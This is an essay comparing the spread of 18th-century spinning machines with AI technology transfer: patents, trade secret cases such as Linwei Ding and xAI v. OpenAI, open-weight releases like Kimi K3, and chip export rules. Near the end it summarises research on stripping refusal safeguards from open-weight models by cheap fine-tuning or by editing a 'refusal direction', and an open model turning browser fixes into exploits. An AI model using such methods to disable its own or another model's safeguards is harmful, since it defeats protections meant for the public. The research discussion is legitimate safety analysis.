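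Patents are usually thought to deter large AI developers from suing each other. Each probably infringes some of the others' patents, so any that sued could expect a suit in return. OpenAI has publicly promised to use its patents only defensively. Some open-weight developers release models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets users use the developer's relevant patents but withdraws that right from anyone who brings a patent suit over the released work.

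This leaves AI closer to the jenny than to the water frame. Patents exist, but people mostly copy published methods without paying for them, and improvements build up much as they did on the mule. The large companies keep the truce because they all have something to lose. A firm that owns patents but makes no models doesn't have that reason to hold back, and neither would a developer going out of business.

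### A patent is no safety measure

When Arkwright asked Parliament in 1782 to restore his patent, he admitted that his specification was incomplete. He said he had left things out on purpose, to keep foreigners from getting the machines. Baines did not believe him. Even if true, this was no defence, because the public grants a patent in exchange for an explanation of the invention. An inventor who wants to keep a method from certain people has to keep it from everyone and do without the patent.

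Anyone who hopes to use patents to keep a dangerous AI capability out of the wrong hands faces the same conflict. A patent owner can refuse to license harmful uses, and a few have. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, licensed its gene-editing patents to the seed company Monsanto on condition that they not be used for gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population. This can work with a company that has a reputation and assets to protect. A criminal group or a hostile government would not ask for a licence, and it could learn how the method works from the published patent.

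US law has long allowed the government to order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if publishing it would harm national security. The patent office grants no patent while the order lasts. Congress also abolished patents for inventions useful only in atomic weapons.

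## Trade secrets and bans on exporting machines

One of Arkwright's workmen revealed the design of the crank and comb, part of Arkwright's carding machine, by chalking it on a table for Hargreaves and his partner Thomas James. James then had one made, according to what his son told Baines. The workman could remember the shape, so he didn't need to steal a machine or a drawing.

Arkwright tried to keep the people who knew his machines. When he hired the clockmaker John Kay in the late 1760s, he had him sign a bond to serve for a fixed term at fixed wages. But Kay could not build the whole spinning machine himself, so they went to Peter Atherton, probably an instrument maker in Warrington, who lent them a smith and watch-tool maker for the heavier parts. Outsiders therefore knew a good deal about the water frame before Arkwright patented it. The bond could keep Kay at work for a few years but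 could not stop him from talking afterwards, and he testified against Arkwright in 1785.

While manufacturers like Arkwright worried mostly about local rivals, Parliament worried about foreign ones, and for more than a century it used laws to try to keep British skills and machines in Britain.

### The laws on artisans and machines

Parliament passed the first of these laws in 1719 in response to John Law, a Scottish financier who ran France's finances and was hiring British watchmakers and metalworkers to work there. The law made such recruiting a crime. Parliament later banned the export of machinery as well, one industry at a time.

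| Year | What the act banned | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 1719 | Recruiting skilled workers to go abroad | Up to £100 and three months in prison for the recruiter. A worker abroad who ignored an official warning to come home lost the right to inherit property in Britain |
| 1750 | The same, with heavier penalties, and exporting tools for making wool and silk cloth | £500 and a year in prison for each worker recruited; £200 for exporting tools |
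| 1774 | Exporting tools for making cotton and linen cloth | £200 |
| 1781 | Exporting any textile machine, or a model or plan of one | £200 and a year in prison |
| 1782 | Recruiting calico printers, and exporting their blocks and plates | £500 and a year in prison |
| 1785 | Exporting many of the tools used in the iron and steel trades | £200 and a year in prison |

These acts left a gap of 24 years in which a person could lawfully export a cotton machine but not a wool one. Holker's son took a jenny to France in 1771, three years before the gap closed, so the best-known early export of the jenny probably broke no law. His father, who had fought for the Jacobites and escaped from a London prison, took a bigger risk when he secretly returned to England in the early 1750s to recruit Lancashire workers for Rouen. Under the 1750 act, he could have been fined £500 and jailed for a year for each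 worker.

The French therefore had the jenny before Britain tried to keep it from them, and its adoption there stalled because of problems with cotton and carding. So its history in France doesn't show whether the export ban worked. The water frame is a better test, because most attempts to take it abroad came after the 1774 ban.

### Getting the water frame to America

In 1775, about nine years after Hargreaves built his jenny, Christopher Tully built one with 24 spindles in Philadelphia, and the *Pennsylvania Magazine* printed an engraving and a description of it. The water frame took much longer to reach America, although several people tried to bring it over.

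In 1783 a shipper named Benjamin Phillips sent a carding machine and three spinning machines to Philadelphia, taken apart and packed as Wedgwood china. Nobody there could put them together, and in 1787 a buyer shipped them back to England. That year Tench Coxe, a Philadelphia merchant who later worked for Alexander Hamilton at the Treasury, paid Andrew Mitchell to get models of Arkwright's machines. Mitchell got the models, but British officials seized his trunk before it left the country. The Massachusetts legislature did manage to get carding and spinning machines, by paying two Scottish brothers, Robert and Alexander Barr, to build them. It then put the machines on show for anyone to copy. Moses Brown, a merchant in Rhode Island, bought machines of this type but could not get them to spin usable yarn.

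Samuel Slater solved Brown's problem. He had been apprenticed at fourteen to Jedediah Strutt, Arkwright's partner, and had spent over six years in Strutt's mill at Milford in Derbyshire, where he learned to run the machines and manage the workers. He finished his term and sailed from London in September 1789, aged 21. He seems to have told nobody in the trade that he was going. He took his indenture, which proved his training, but no drawings or anything else that the 1781 act covered.

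Slater looked at Brown's machines early in 1790, said they were no good, and agreed to build new ones, reusing what parts he could. Building them still took him most of a year, with help from a woodworker and a family of ironworkers. His carding machine did not work at first because the wire teeth were set wrong. In December 1790 the mill at Pawtucket began spinning on 72 spindles, nineteen years after Arkwright set up at Cromford.

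### How much delay the laws bought

The export ban does not account for all nineteen years. America was at war with Britain for eight of them, had little capital to spare for mills, and could buy British cloth cheaply once peace came. Under the same British laws, the water frame reached Germany in thirteen years. Johann Gottfried Brügelmann had a water-frame mill, which he named Cromford, running near Düsseldorf by 1784.

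The seizure of Mitchell's trunk is the ban's clearest success, but it probably didn't matter much. Philadelphia already had real machines that nobody could assemble, and Rhode Island had machines that nobody could run. A set of models would probably have gone unused too. The Americans lacked someone who had worked in a mill, and the laws were much less effective at stopping people than at stopping shipments of machinery. The 1719 act punished recruiters, but nobody had recruited Slater. He went on his own, reportedly after reading in a newspaper that an American state was paying rewards for textile machinery.

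The historian David Jeremy came to a similar view in *Damming the Flood* (1977). Customs officers could search only a fraction of cargoes and often did not recognise what they found, and influential people in Britain disagreed about whether the ban was a good idea. His *Transatlantic Industrial Revolution* (1981) follows several textile technologies to the United States and finds that emigrant workers were the most important carriers.

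According to J. R. Harris's *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer* (1998), French governments spent heavily on British workers and machines for most of the eighteenth century and got plenty of both. They had much less success with trades that depended on burning coal, such as steelmaking and glassmaking. Workers in these trades learned over years, alongside others doing the same work, to judge a furnace by its colour and a melt by its feel. One recruit could not bring all of this knowledge with him, and often he couldn't have explained it to the officials who were paying him. Harris's evidence suggests that the time it took to learn such skills protected British industry more than the law did.

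The laws made transfers riskier and more expensive, and must have deterred some people. It seems reasonable to guess that they delayed the spread of the more complicated machines by a few years, and that of the jenny perhaps not at all. Parliament repealed the emigration ban in 1824, when skilled British workers were already all over the Continent. From 1825 the Board of Trade could license exports of machinery, and Parliament repealed the export ban in 1843. The export ban lasted longer largely because cotton manufacturers wanted to keep good machines from their foreign competitors, though the machine-makers wanted to sell to them.

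Democracies no longer forbid engineers to emigrate, but in March 2025 *The Information* reported that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. Governments still restrict exports of equipment, and the most important of these restrictions are the American limits on selling AI chips to China. AI developers rely mainly on trade secret law to keep knowledge inside the company.

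### What trade secret law protects

Under US federal law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because other people don't know it and can't readily find it out, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden writes in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that a leading model's weights and training methods "comfortably satisfy" both conditions. The owner doesn't have to file an application or publish anything, and the right lasts as long as the information stays secret.

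Reasonable measures need not be perfect. Companies usually have employees sign confidentiality agreements, limit who can open which files, and keep logs. In *du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), photographers flew over a half-built du Pont chemical plant in Texas and took pictures that might have let a rival work out a secret process. A US appeals court held that this was improper, and that du Pont did not have to put a roof over the building site to keep its rights. By the same reasoning, keeping the jennies in a barn might have counted as a reasonable measure if Hargreaves had also made his workers and visitors promise secrecy.

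He would still have lost the secret when he sold a jenny, because buyers may take apart what they have bought and study it. The federal statute expressly permits this reverse engineering, along with working out the same thing independently, and European law has similar rules. These rules exist because trade secret law punishes bad conduct, such as theft and broken promises, and does not give anyone an exclusive right to an idea. If it also stopped honest rivals, it would work like a patent that never expired and did not require the inventor to disclose the invention.

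James's chalk drawing, by contrast, would give Arkwright a good case today against both James and the workman. The workman presumably owed Arkwright confidentiality, and James knew who employed him and still had the part made. But this would have had to happen before December 1775, because after that Arkwright's own patent described the device publicly and it was no longer secret.

Publication can end a trade secret even when the publisher stole it. In October 1999 someone posted online a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, which contained secrets belonging to the industry body that licensed the encryption. The body sued within three months and won an order against the people reposting the program. In 2004 a California appeals court reversed the order because the program had by then spread so widely that there was probably no secret left to protect. A court can order the original thief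 to pay damages and can forbid people who knew of the theft to use what they took. But it can't restore secrecy once thousands of people have learned the information, most of them without doing anything wrong.

A company whose trade secret is stolen needs a court order within days, before the secret spreads, whereas a patent owner can wait years to sue and still collect damages.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

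Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. About three years later, while an early-stage Chinese company was trying to recruit him, he began copying files about the data centres where Google trains large models. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), the files covered the hardware and the software that runs it, and some concerned the design of Google's own chips. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* puts the total at thousands of pages.

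His method was fairly simple. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account, which kept Google's monitoring from catching them. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office door. He also founded a company there and told potential investors that it would replicate and improve on Google's computing platform. Google first noticed some of his uploads in December 2023, about nineteen months after he began, even though its precautions were reasonable enough to satisfy a jury.

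In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which is theft meant to benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

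Each of those carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release, a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). By coincidence, the prison term is nearly the same as the one the 1781 act prescribed for exporting a spinning machine.

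Ding has appealed. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions cover five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). They can make it harder for these companies to do business with Americans, but they can't recover whatever Ding's associates had already learned.

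It's hard to say what the theft was worth to anyone. Ding took designs and code for a system that runs on Google's own chips in its own buildings, and a start-up with the documents would have had neither. The case resembles the crates in Philadelphia more than a theft of model weights. Ding's prison sentence may reflect how little came of the theft. If so, we can't infer from it how courts would treat a thief who did real damage.

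### xAI against OpenAI

Ding's prosecutors had to prove what one man took. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tried to hold a rival responsible for what departing employees had taken, which is much harder.

Eight people left xAI for OpenAI around the same time in 2025. xAI alleges that one engineer, Xuechen Li, uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account, and that another, Jimmy Fraiture, copied code to his own device. The company sued Li in August 2025 and OpenAI in September. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) recounts that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026 because xAI had pointed to the departures but not to anything OpenAI had done. xAI tried again in March.

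The new complaint concentrated on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said that his slides covered its training recipes, which of them had worked best, and the problems it had run into with Grok 4, its leading model at the time. The first page was marked confidential. In June the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, found that this was still not enough, for three main reasons:

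- Asking candidates about their previous work is a normal part of hiring and does not amount to encouraging them to reveal secrets.
- xAI had not shown that the interviewers knew or should have known that they were hearing trade secrets. It did not say how much detail Li went into, or even whether he displayed the slides.
- Even if they had known, merely hearing a secret is not misappropriation. A company has to do something to acquire it, or else disclose it or use it.

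The third point makes this case very different from that of the chalked pattern. Once James had the part made, anyone who looked at his carding machine could have seen it, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can see how it trains its models.

xAI's early success against Li also weakened its case against OpenAI. It had won a temporary order barring him from working there until it confirmed that all its confidential information in his possession was gone, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that, since Li never started, xAI could hardly argue that OpenAI had used what he took through his work there. This was surely still the right order to ask for. Keeping the secret was worth more to xAI than a better lawsuit.

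xAI has appealed. MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) reports its argument that the decision sets "an impossibly high bar" and gives dishonest companies a guide to avoiding liability. There is something to this. A company usually can't find out what a rival did with its secrets until a court orders the rival to hand over documents, and under this ruling it may never get that far. But the opposite rule would let any company sue a competitor for interviewing its staff, and search the competitor's files on the strength of it. xAI's separate suit against Li, who denies wrongdoing, was still going in June, according to The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026).

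### Proving that someone used a secret

Owners of ordinary software sometimes catch copyists by their mistakes. A judge let Autodesk's suit against a maker of similar design software continue because the rival's program had the same odd bugs. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company persuaded a court that its former executives' new firm had used its code. The new firm had demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after one of the executives left, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed it independently in that time. The firm had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof.

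AI developers improve their models so often that a sudden jump in ability is weak evidence of theft. Beck Reed Riden adds that even the people who build these models don't fully understand how they work, so nobody may be able to trace a stolen file's effect on one. This worry seems somewhat overstated, because a plaintiff doesn't need to explain a model's inner workings if the defendant's records show engineers copying the plaintiff's code into the training system. Getting a judge to order access to those records is difficult, and xAI failed at that stage.

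### What employees may take with them

Most technical knowledge that moves between AI companies moves lawfully. Employees may take their general skill and experience to a new job, including an instinct for what is worth trying, but not files or specific secrets. The law is less clear about much of what falls between these, such as an engineer's memory that a certain training method wasted three months. The engineer will avoid that method at the next company without telling anyone about it, and it's hard to see how a court could stop that.

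A non-compete clause avoids the problem by barring the employee from working for competitors for a time. California, where most of the leading American AI developers are based, refuses to enforce almost all such clauses for employees. Courts in some other states may also stop a person from taking a job they could hardly do without using their old employer's secrets. California courts reject this doctrine, known as "inevitable disclosure", because they regard it as imposing a non-compete clause the employee never signed.

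Some other places allow non-compete clauses. English courts enforce one if it goes no further than needed to protect the employer's legitimate interests, and Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some researchers in Britain on full pay for up to a year before they could join a rival. China allows clauses of up to two years for senior and technical staff, if the employer pays compensation. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationally in 2024, but a Texas court blocked the rule before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025.

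Open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year, so a researcher's specific knowledge may be mostly out of date by the time a year-long clause runs out, although their skill will not be. Slater was bound to Strutt for over six years, and his knowledge was still enough to start an industry in 1790, because cotton machinery changed more slowly and the country he went to was much further behind.

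### Which secrets lasted

In cotton, the secrets that lasted longest were the ones nobody could learn by looking at the finished machine. Hargreaves kept the jenny to his household for perhaps two years, and after that, seeing it was enough to copy it. The water frame took thirteen years to reach Germany and nineteen to reach America in working order, because it needed a set of preparing machines and someone who knew how to run them together. The furnace skills that Harris studied took even longer to spread, even though their owners made little effort to hide them.

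AI developers' secrets seem to follow the same pattern, but faster. A company can't hide that a new capability exists once it sells it, and rivals learn what to aim for from that alone. The general method often gets out within months, through papers, former employees and other researchers' guesses. Detailed recipes, records of failed experiments and the skill of keeping thousands of chips working together for weeks probably stay secret longer. But rivals can find substitutes without learning the originals, so a secret may last long after it has stopped giving its owner a lead.

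Complexity does not protect model weights as it protected textile machines, because a thief can run a model without understanding it, on ordinary rented chips if the model is small enough. Phillips's machines sat in Philadelphia for four years because nobody could be found to assemble them. Running stolen weights takes suitable hardware and a competent engineer, and thousands of companies have both.

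## What happens when a model's weights are released

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI began selling access to its largest model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. In its announcement, the *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, Moonshot promised to release the weights by 27 July, and it published them on that date. The same day, Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven providers were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that routes customers' requests to many different models. By comparison, the jenny took about three years to get from Hargreaves' cottage to manufacturers in three other towns.

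K3 spread faster mainly because a file of weights is the working machine as well as its design, so a copy needs no joiner.

### Uploading and downloading

Moonshot uploaded K3 to Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for anyone to download. By November 2026 the site had more than three million public models, according to its autumn report, which 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) summarises.

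To run a model, a user needs its weights and a program that loads them into memory and carries out the calculations in the right order. K3's design did not suit the way such programs usually save finished work for reuse. According to the technology site i-SCOOP, Moonshot wrote the missing code and contributed it to vLLM, a free program for running models. Other users therefore did not have to write it themselves. Moonshot also published a report on how it had trained K3, along with some of the tools it had used, according to its Chinese release statement, *Kimi K3开放日*.

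The size of the file depends on how many parameters the model has (for practical purposes, these are the weights) and how many bits the developer uses to store each one. There are eight bits in a byte, so:

$$\text{size in bytes} = \frac{\text{parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

*Kimi K3*, the technical description by the developer, Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in a 4-bit format, which would take up 1.4 terabytes. Willison reports that the actual download is 1.56 terabytes. Most of the difference comes from the format, in which every 32 parameters share an extra 8 bits that set their scale. This raises the average to 4.25 bits per parameter and the total to 1.49 terabytes. Moonshot probably stored a small share of the parameters more precisely, which would explain the rest.

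| Model | Bits per parameter | Size by the formula | Download at one gigabit a second | Hardware to run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 3.1 hours | A server with many accelerators |
| A 30-billion-parameter model | 16 | 60 gigabytes | 8 minutes | One large data-centre accelerator |
| The same model, compressed | 4 | 15 gigabytes | 2 minutes | One good graphics card |

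Downloading K3 takes about three and a half hours. On a home connection a tenth as fast, it takes about a day and a half, which is inconvenient but not much of a barrier.

K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, or short piece of text, but the ones it uses change from token to token, so the machine has to hold all 2.8 trillion in memory. Moonshot's description lists a compatible Dell server with Nvidia B300 accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic that AI models need. Eight of these have about 2.3 terabytes of memory between them, enough for one server to run one copy of K3 and hold the text it is processing. i-SCOOP reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, but that advice is for companies serving many customers at once.

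### Copies of copies

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) mentions sources of models besides Hugging Face: other download sites, such as ModelScope, and cloud companies that keep their own copies of popular models. A developer that changes its mind about a release can delete its own page but not the copies held elsewhere.

In April 2024, a Microsoft research team released a model called WizardLM-2, then withdrew it because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. 404 Media reported that people had already downloaded the weights and put them back online.

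Other people also change the files. The simplest change is quantisation, which means storing each number in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the file by three-quarters, usually with a small loss of quality, so a 30-billion-parameter model can run on a gaming computer. Moonshot had already trained K3 to work at 4 bits, so compressing it further would probably reduce its quality more.

Volunteers and small groups do much of this work. According to Hugging Face (2026), independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17 per cent before 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025, and many of these developers compress, adapt and redistribute other developers' models. They have no counterpart in the history of the jenny, where a builder who wanted a smaller machine had to build one.

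A user can also fine-tune the model on new examples. This often produces only a small add-on file, perhaps a hundredth the size of the original, which changes the model's behaviour when a user loads both. Other people can then modify the result further. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that 7 per cent of downloads went to models at least two such steps removed from the original.

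Most people who use a very large open-weight model pay a hosting company to run it rather than downloading it. This is like paying the developer of a closed model, except that they can choose between hosts. Most of the seven providers charged the same for K3 as Moonshot did.

### Counting downloads and derivatives

Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models. They counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, up from 339 million a year earlier, so the total doubled about every four and a half months. The number of jennies doubled more slowly, every seventeen to twenty-two months.

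Download counts don't measure how many people use a model. Hugging Face records a download whenever software requests the model's files, and companies' automated tests may fetch the same small model over and over. But a hosting company may download a model once and run it for a million customers. Lambert and Brand point out that downloads, derivatives and hosted traffic all show similar trends, so the figures are probably good enough for ranking developers.

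Download counts also differ in what they include. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models reached 3 billion downloads in six months. Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, which would come to less than a billion over six months at the same rate. Downloads may have sped up, but Lambert and Brand also leave out many specialised models.

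Counts of Qwen derivatives differ by about a factor of two. In August 2026 Alibaba said people had made more than 300,000 models from Qwen, while a Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, put the number at 151,448. The larger count came from the interested party, as it did with Colquhoun's jennies. Tagging probably explains much of the gap. In March, Hugging Face had counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives, but more than 200,000 if it included every model tagged Qwen.

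The number of Qwen derivatives grew by a steady 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of 2026. By the end of November there were more than 170,000, about what you would expect at that rate. If the rate holds, the total will take roughly two years to double, so at this stage the number of derivatives is growing a little more slowly than the number of jennies did.

Most published models go almost unused. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese article on Hugging Face's summer report, says that 1.5 per cent of the models account for 99.2 per cent of the downloads. Among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters have 83 per cent of all downloads, and those with over 100 billion have 1 per cent. Many of the small models are tools for jobs such as sorting documents, rather than chatbots. Lambert and Brand exclude most of these tools but still find that models with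 under ten billion parameters get about three-quarters of downloads.

Interest also fades quickly. Hugging Face cites research finding that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average, so a cumulative total must include many files that nobody opens any more.

Traffic through hosting services is a closer measure of use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an open-weight developer, DeepSeek, received the most requests on OpenRouter for the first time, and that eight of the ten models that handled the most text there were open-weight. OpenRouter's customers, however, are people who like to compare options, and its figures leave out anyone who goes directly to OpenAI or Anthropic or runs a model on their own computer.

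### Easy to copy, slower to adopt

A survey of software developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData found that 79 per cent used open models, 71 per cent used closed ones, and half used both. But open models were 12 percentage points less likely to be used in a finished product or service.

When Mozilla asked developers about their difficulties with open models, 27 per cent named the cost of hardware and computing, 26 per cent security and compliance, 24 per cent maintenance, and 23 per cent the complexity of deployment. Only 17 per cent said the models weren't good enough. Developers who had given up on open models were no more likely than the rest to complain about cost, but they complained more about the work of keeping a model running. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it had no reason to exaggerate these problems.

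*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates progress in AI methods from two later stages, building useful products and getting them adopted. It argues that these later stages determine how quickly AI spreads. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work around the new motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, especially in work where mistakes are dangerous and organisations need to test a system thoroughly before relying on it.

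They also doubt that AI has spread unusually fast so far. A survey in August 2024 found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, which was faster early adoption than the personal computer had. But most of them used it so little that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, and trying a chatbot costs far less than buying a computer did. These are fair reasons not to judge AI's spread by the number of users, though a survey from 2024 is weak evidence of how intensively people use AI at the end of 2026.

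AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim that advanced AI will be slow to spread. The group expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that estimates based on today's systems no longer apply. Anyone who doubts that forecast has little reason to accept the conclusion. A more modest argument, which doesn't depend on the forecast, is that AI can do some of the work of installing AI. In September 2026, about one in seven new projects on Hugging Face came from software that identified itself as an AI agent. If agents can deploy and maintain models, they will remove some of the obstacles that Mozilla's developers named, but they won't do much about the price of hardware or a hospital's duty to test what it buys.

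Businesses will probably take much longer to adopt a model than to download it, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but that delay is not much protection against misuse. A criminal doesn't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a compliance department, and one competent group with one copy may be enough to do serious harm.

### Chips as the complement

A model needs chips, just as the jenny needed good rovings, but chips are easier to get than good rovings were in Normandy. A company that wants to use K3 can rent a server and stop paying when it has finished. If each accelerator costs $5 an hour, eight cost $40 an hour.

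Training takes far more. A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and each token of training text. Suppose that Moonshot trained K3, with its 104 billion active parameters, on 30 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (1.04 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{13}) \approx 1.9 \times 10^{25} \text{ operations}$$

An accelerator that keeps up a million billion operations a second would take about 590 years to do this, and 2,000 of them would take three and a half months. The estimate leaves out fine-tuning, experiments and failed attempts, which can add a great deal.

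Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using data centres abroad to train on Nvidia chips that they could not import. Unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely.

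Limits like these affect training new models much more than running released ones. The rule doesn't affect existing copies of K3, and companies outside China can keep running them. Even inside China, K3 would fit on seventeen Nvidia H20s, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market that Moonshot used for several of its own tests. Hugging Face says Chinese developers are also releasing models with support for Chinese-made chips.

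Chip controls matter for running models on a large scale. A Chinese company with a hundred million customers needs a huge number of accelerators to serve them, and a shortage would mean slower answers or higher prices. But the controls would do little to stop a small group from running a dangerous model, since the group might need only one server, or a single graphics card for a 30-billion-parameter model. Mozilla found that the best model for a single card scored 23 points below the leader on a general index of ability. That is a large gap on an index where the strong open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored about 49, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*. The gap may not offer protection for long, because Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for consumer hardware have caught up with earlier leading models within a year.

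It is too early to know what the November rule will do. Rai wrote in August, three months before the rule took effect, that export controls did not seem to be slowing Chinese developers. If the rule does slow them, American companies will be affected too, because most of the American open-weight models with over 100 billion parameters in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones.

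### What a licence can do

Developers usually release weights under a licence that sets conditions on their use. K3's licence lets most people use the model freely, but a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in a year. Willison gives Moonshot credit for calling this "open weight" rather than "open source". Terms this restrictive are unusual in China. According to 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026), more than 80 per cent of Chinese models with over 20 billion parameters have fairly permissive licences.

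It is doubtful whether developers own any copyright in their weights. American copyright law protects only works by human authors, as an appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a picture produced by an AI system. Engineers choose the training data and the method, but a program, not a person, sets each of the billions of numbers in the weights. A developer could answer that a photographer doesn't place each grain of a photograph either. Still, a photographer usually has a good idea of how the photograph will look, whereas nobody can foresee the weights.

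Whether copyright covers model weights matters because copyright binds everyone, whereas a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that a programmer who gave away software for model railways could use copyright to enforce his licence's conditions. If weights have no copyright, a developer can probably enforce its terms only against people who accepted them, and not against someone who got the file from a friend without agreeing to them.

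Moonshot's condition may still work reasonably well, because it applies to large hosting companies. These companies advertise their prices, have enough money to be worth suing, and may want Moonshot's help with the next model. Arkwright could collect fees from mills for similar reasons, while Hargreaves got nothing from people who used jennies at home.

Rules about what people do with a model are much harder to enforce. Longpre and colleagues found that licences with acceptable-use policies, which forbid purposes such as making weapons, were replacing licences without such limits. Meta's Llama licence prohibited military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military intelligence tool on a Llama model. Meta called this unauthorised but could do little else. Those researchers had published papers about their work, but if someone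 runs a model at home and tells no one, the developer doesn't know whom to sue.

Acceptable-use policies still have some effect on companies with lawyers, and they give a hosting company grounds to cut off a customer. They do not hinder someone already planning a serious crime.

### The case for release

Releasing weights lets outsiders examine a model directly instead of relying on its developer's description. They can test it as often as they like, inspect its internal calculations, and repeat one another's experiments on a version that doesn't change. According to Hugging Face's autumn report, three times as many papers at the latest round of the main machine-learning conferences used only open-weight models as used only closed ones. This scrutiny is limited because developers seldom publish their training data. Mozilla found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined disclosed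 that data in the way the standard definition of open source requires.

Release also increases competition. On a test of software engineering, GLM-5.3 solved 69 per cent of the tasks at an average cost of $3.99, and Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 solved 70 per cent at $13.41. Tunguz (2026), an investor, concludes that such cheap competition makes closed developers work harder rather than discouraging innovation. That may be true while investors are willing to pay for the next model, but a few months of price cuts can't settle whether developers will be adequately rewarded for their work, which was Crompton's problem with the mule.

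Nobody can take a downloaded model away from its users, which is the main attraction for many of them. Rai mentions that the United States briefly banned overseas access to Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. Foreign companies with open weights on their own servers did not have to worry about losing access. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that is small enough to run on a phone and works without a signal.

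### The case against, and marginal risk

The main objection to releasing a dangerous model's weights is that the release is permanent. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a customer, or correct a fault for everyone at once. Once it releases the weights, it can't do any of this for copies on other people's machines.

The safeguards inside the model don't last either, because fine-tuning can undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Gade and colleagues (2023), in *BadLlama*, removed most of the refusals from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 without noticeably reducing its general ability. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the internal calculations of thirteen open models on harmful and harmless requests, and in each one found a single pattern that largely controlled refusal.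 Editing the weights to suppress that pattern made the models comply with harmful requests. Open weights are supposed to allow this kind of research, but the findings also gave everyone a cheap way to remove the safeguards.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model seems to work better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning meant to teach them the missing material, but they could still use such information if someone supplied it with a question. The approach is also less promising for hacking, because the dangerous skill is close to ordinary programming.

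Models with released weights already pose a practical hacking risk. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, after the fixes became public but before users received them. A closed model might be able to do the same, but its developer would have some chance of noticing.

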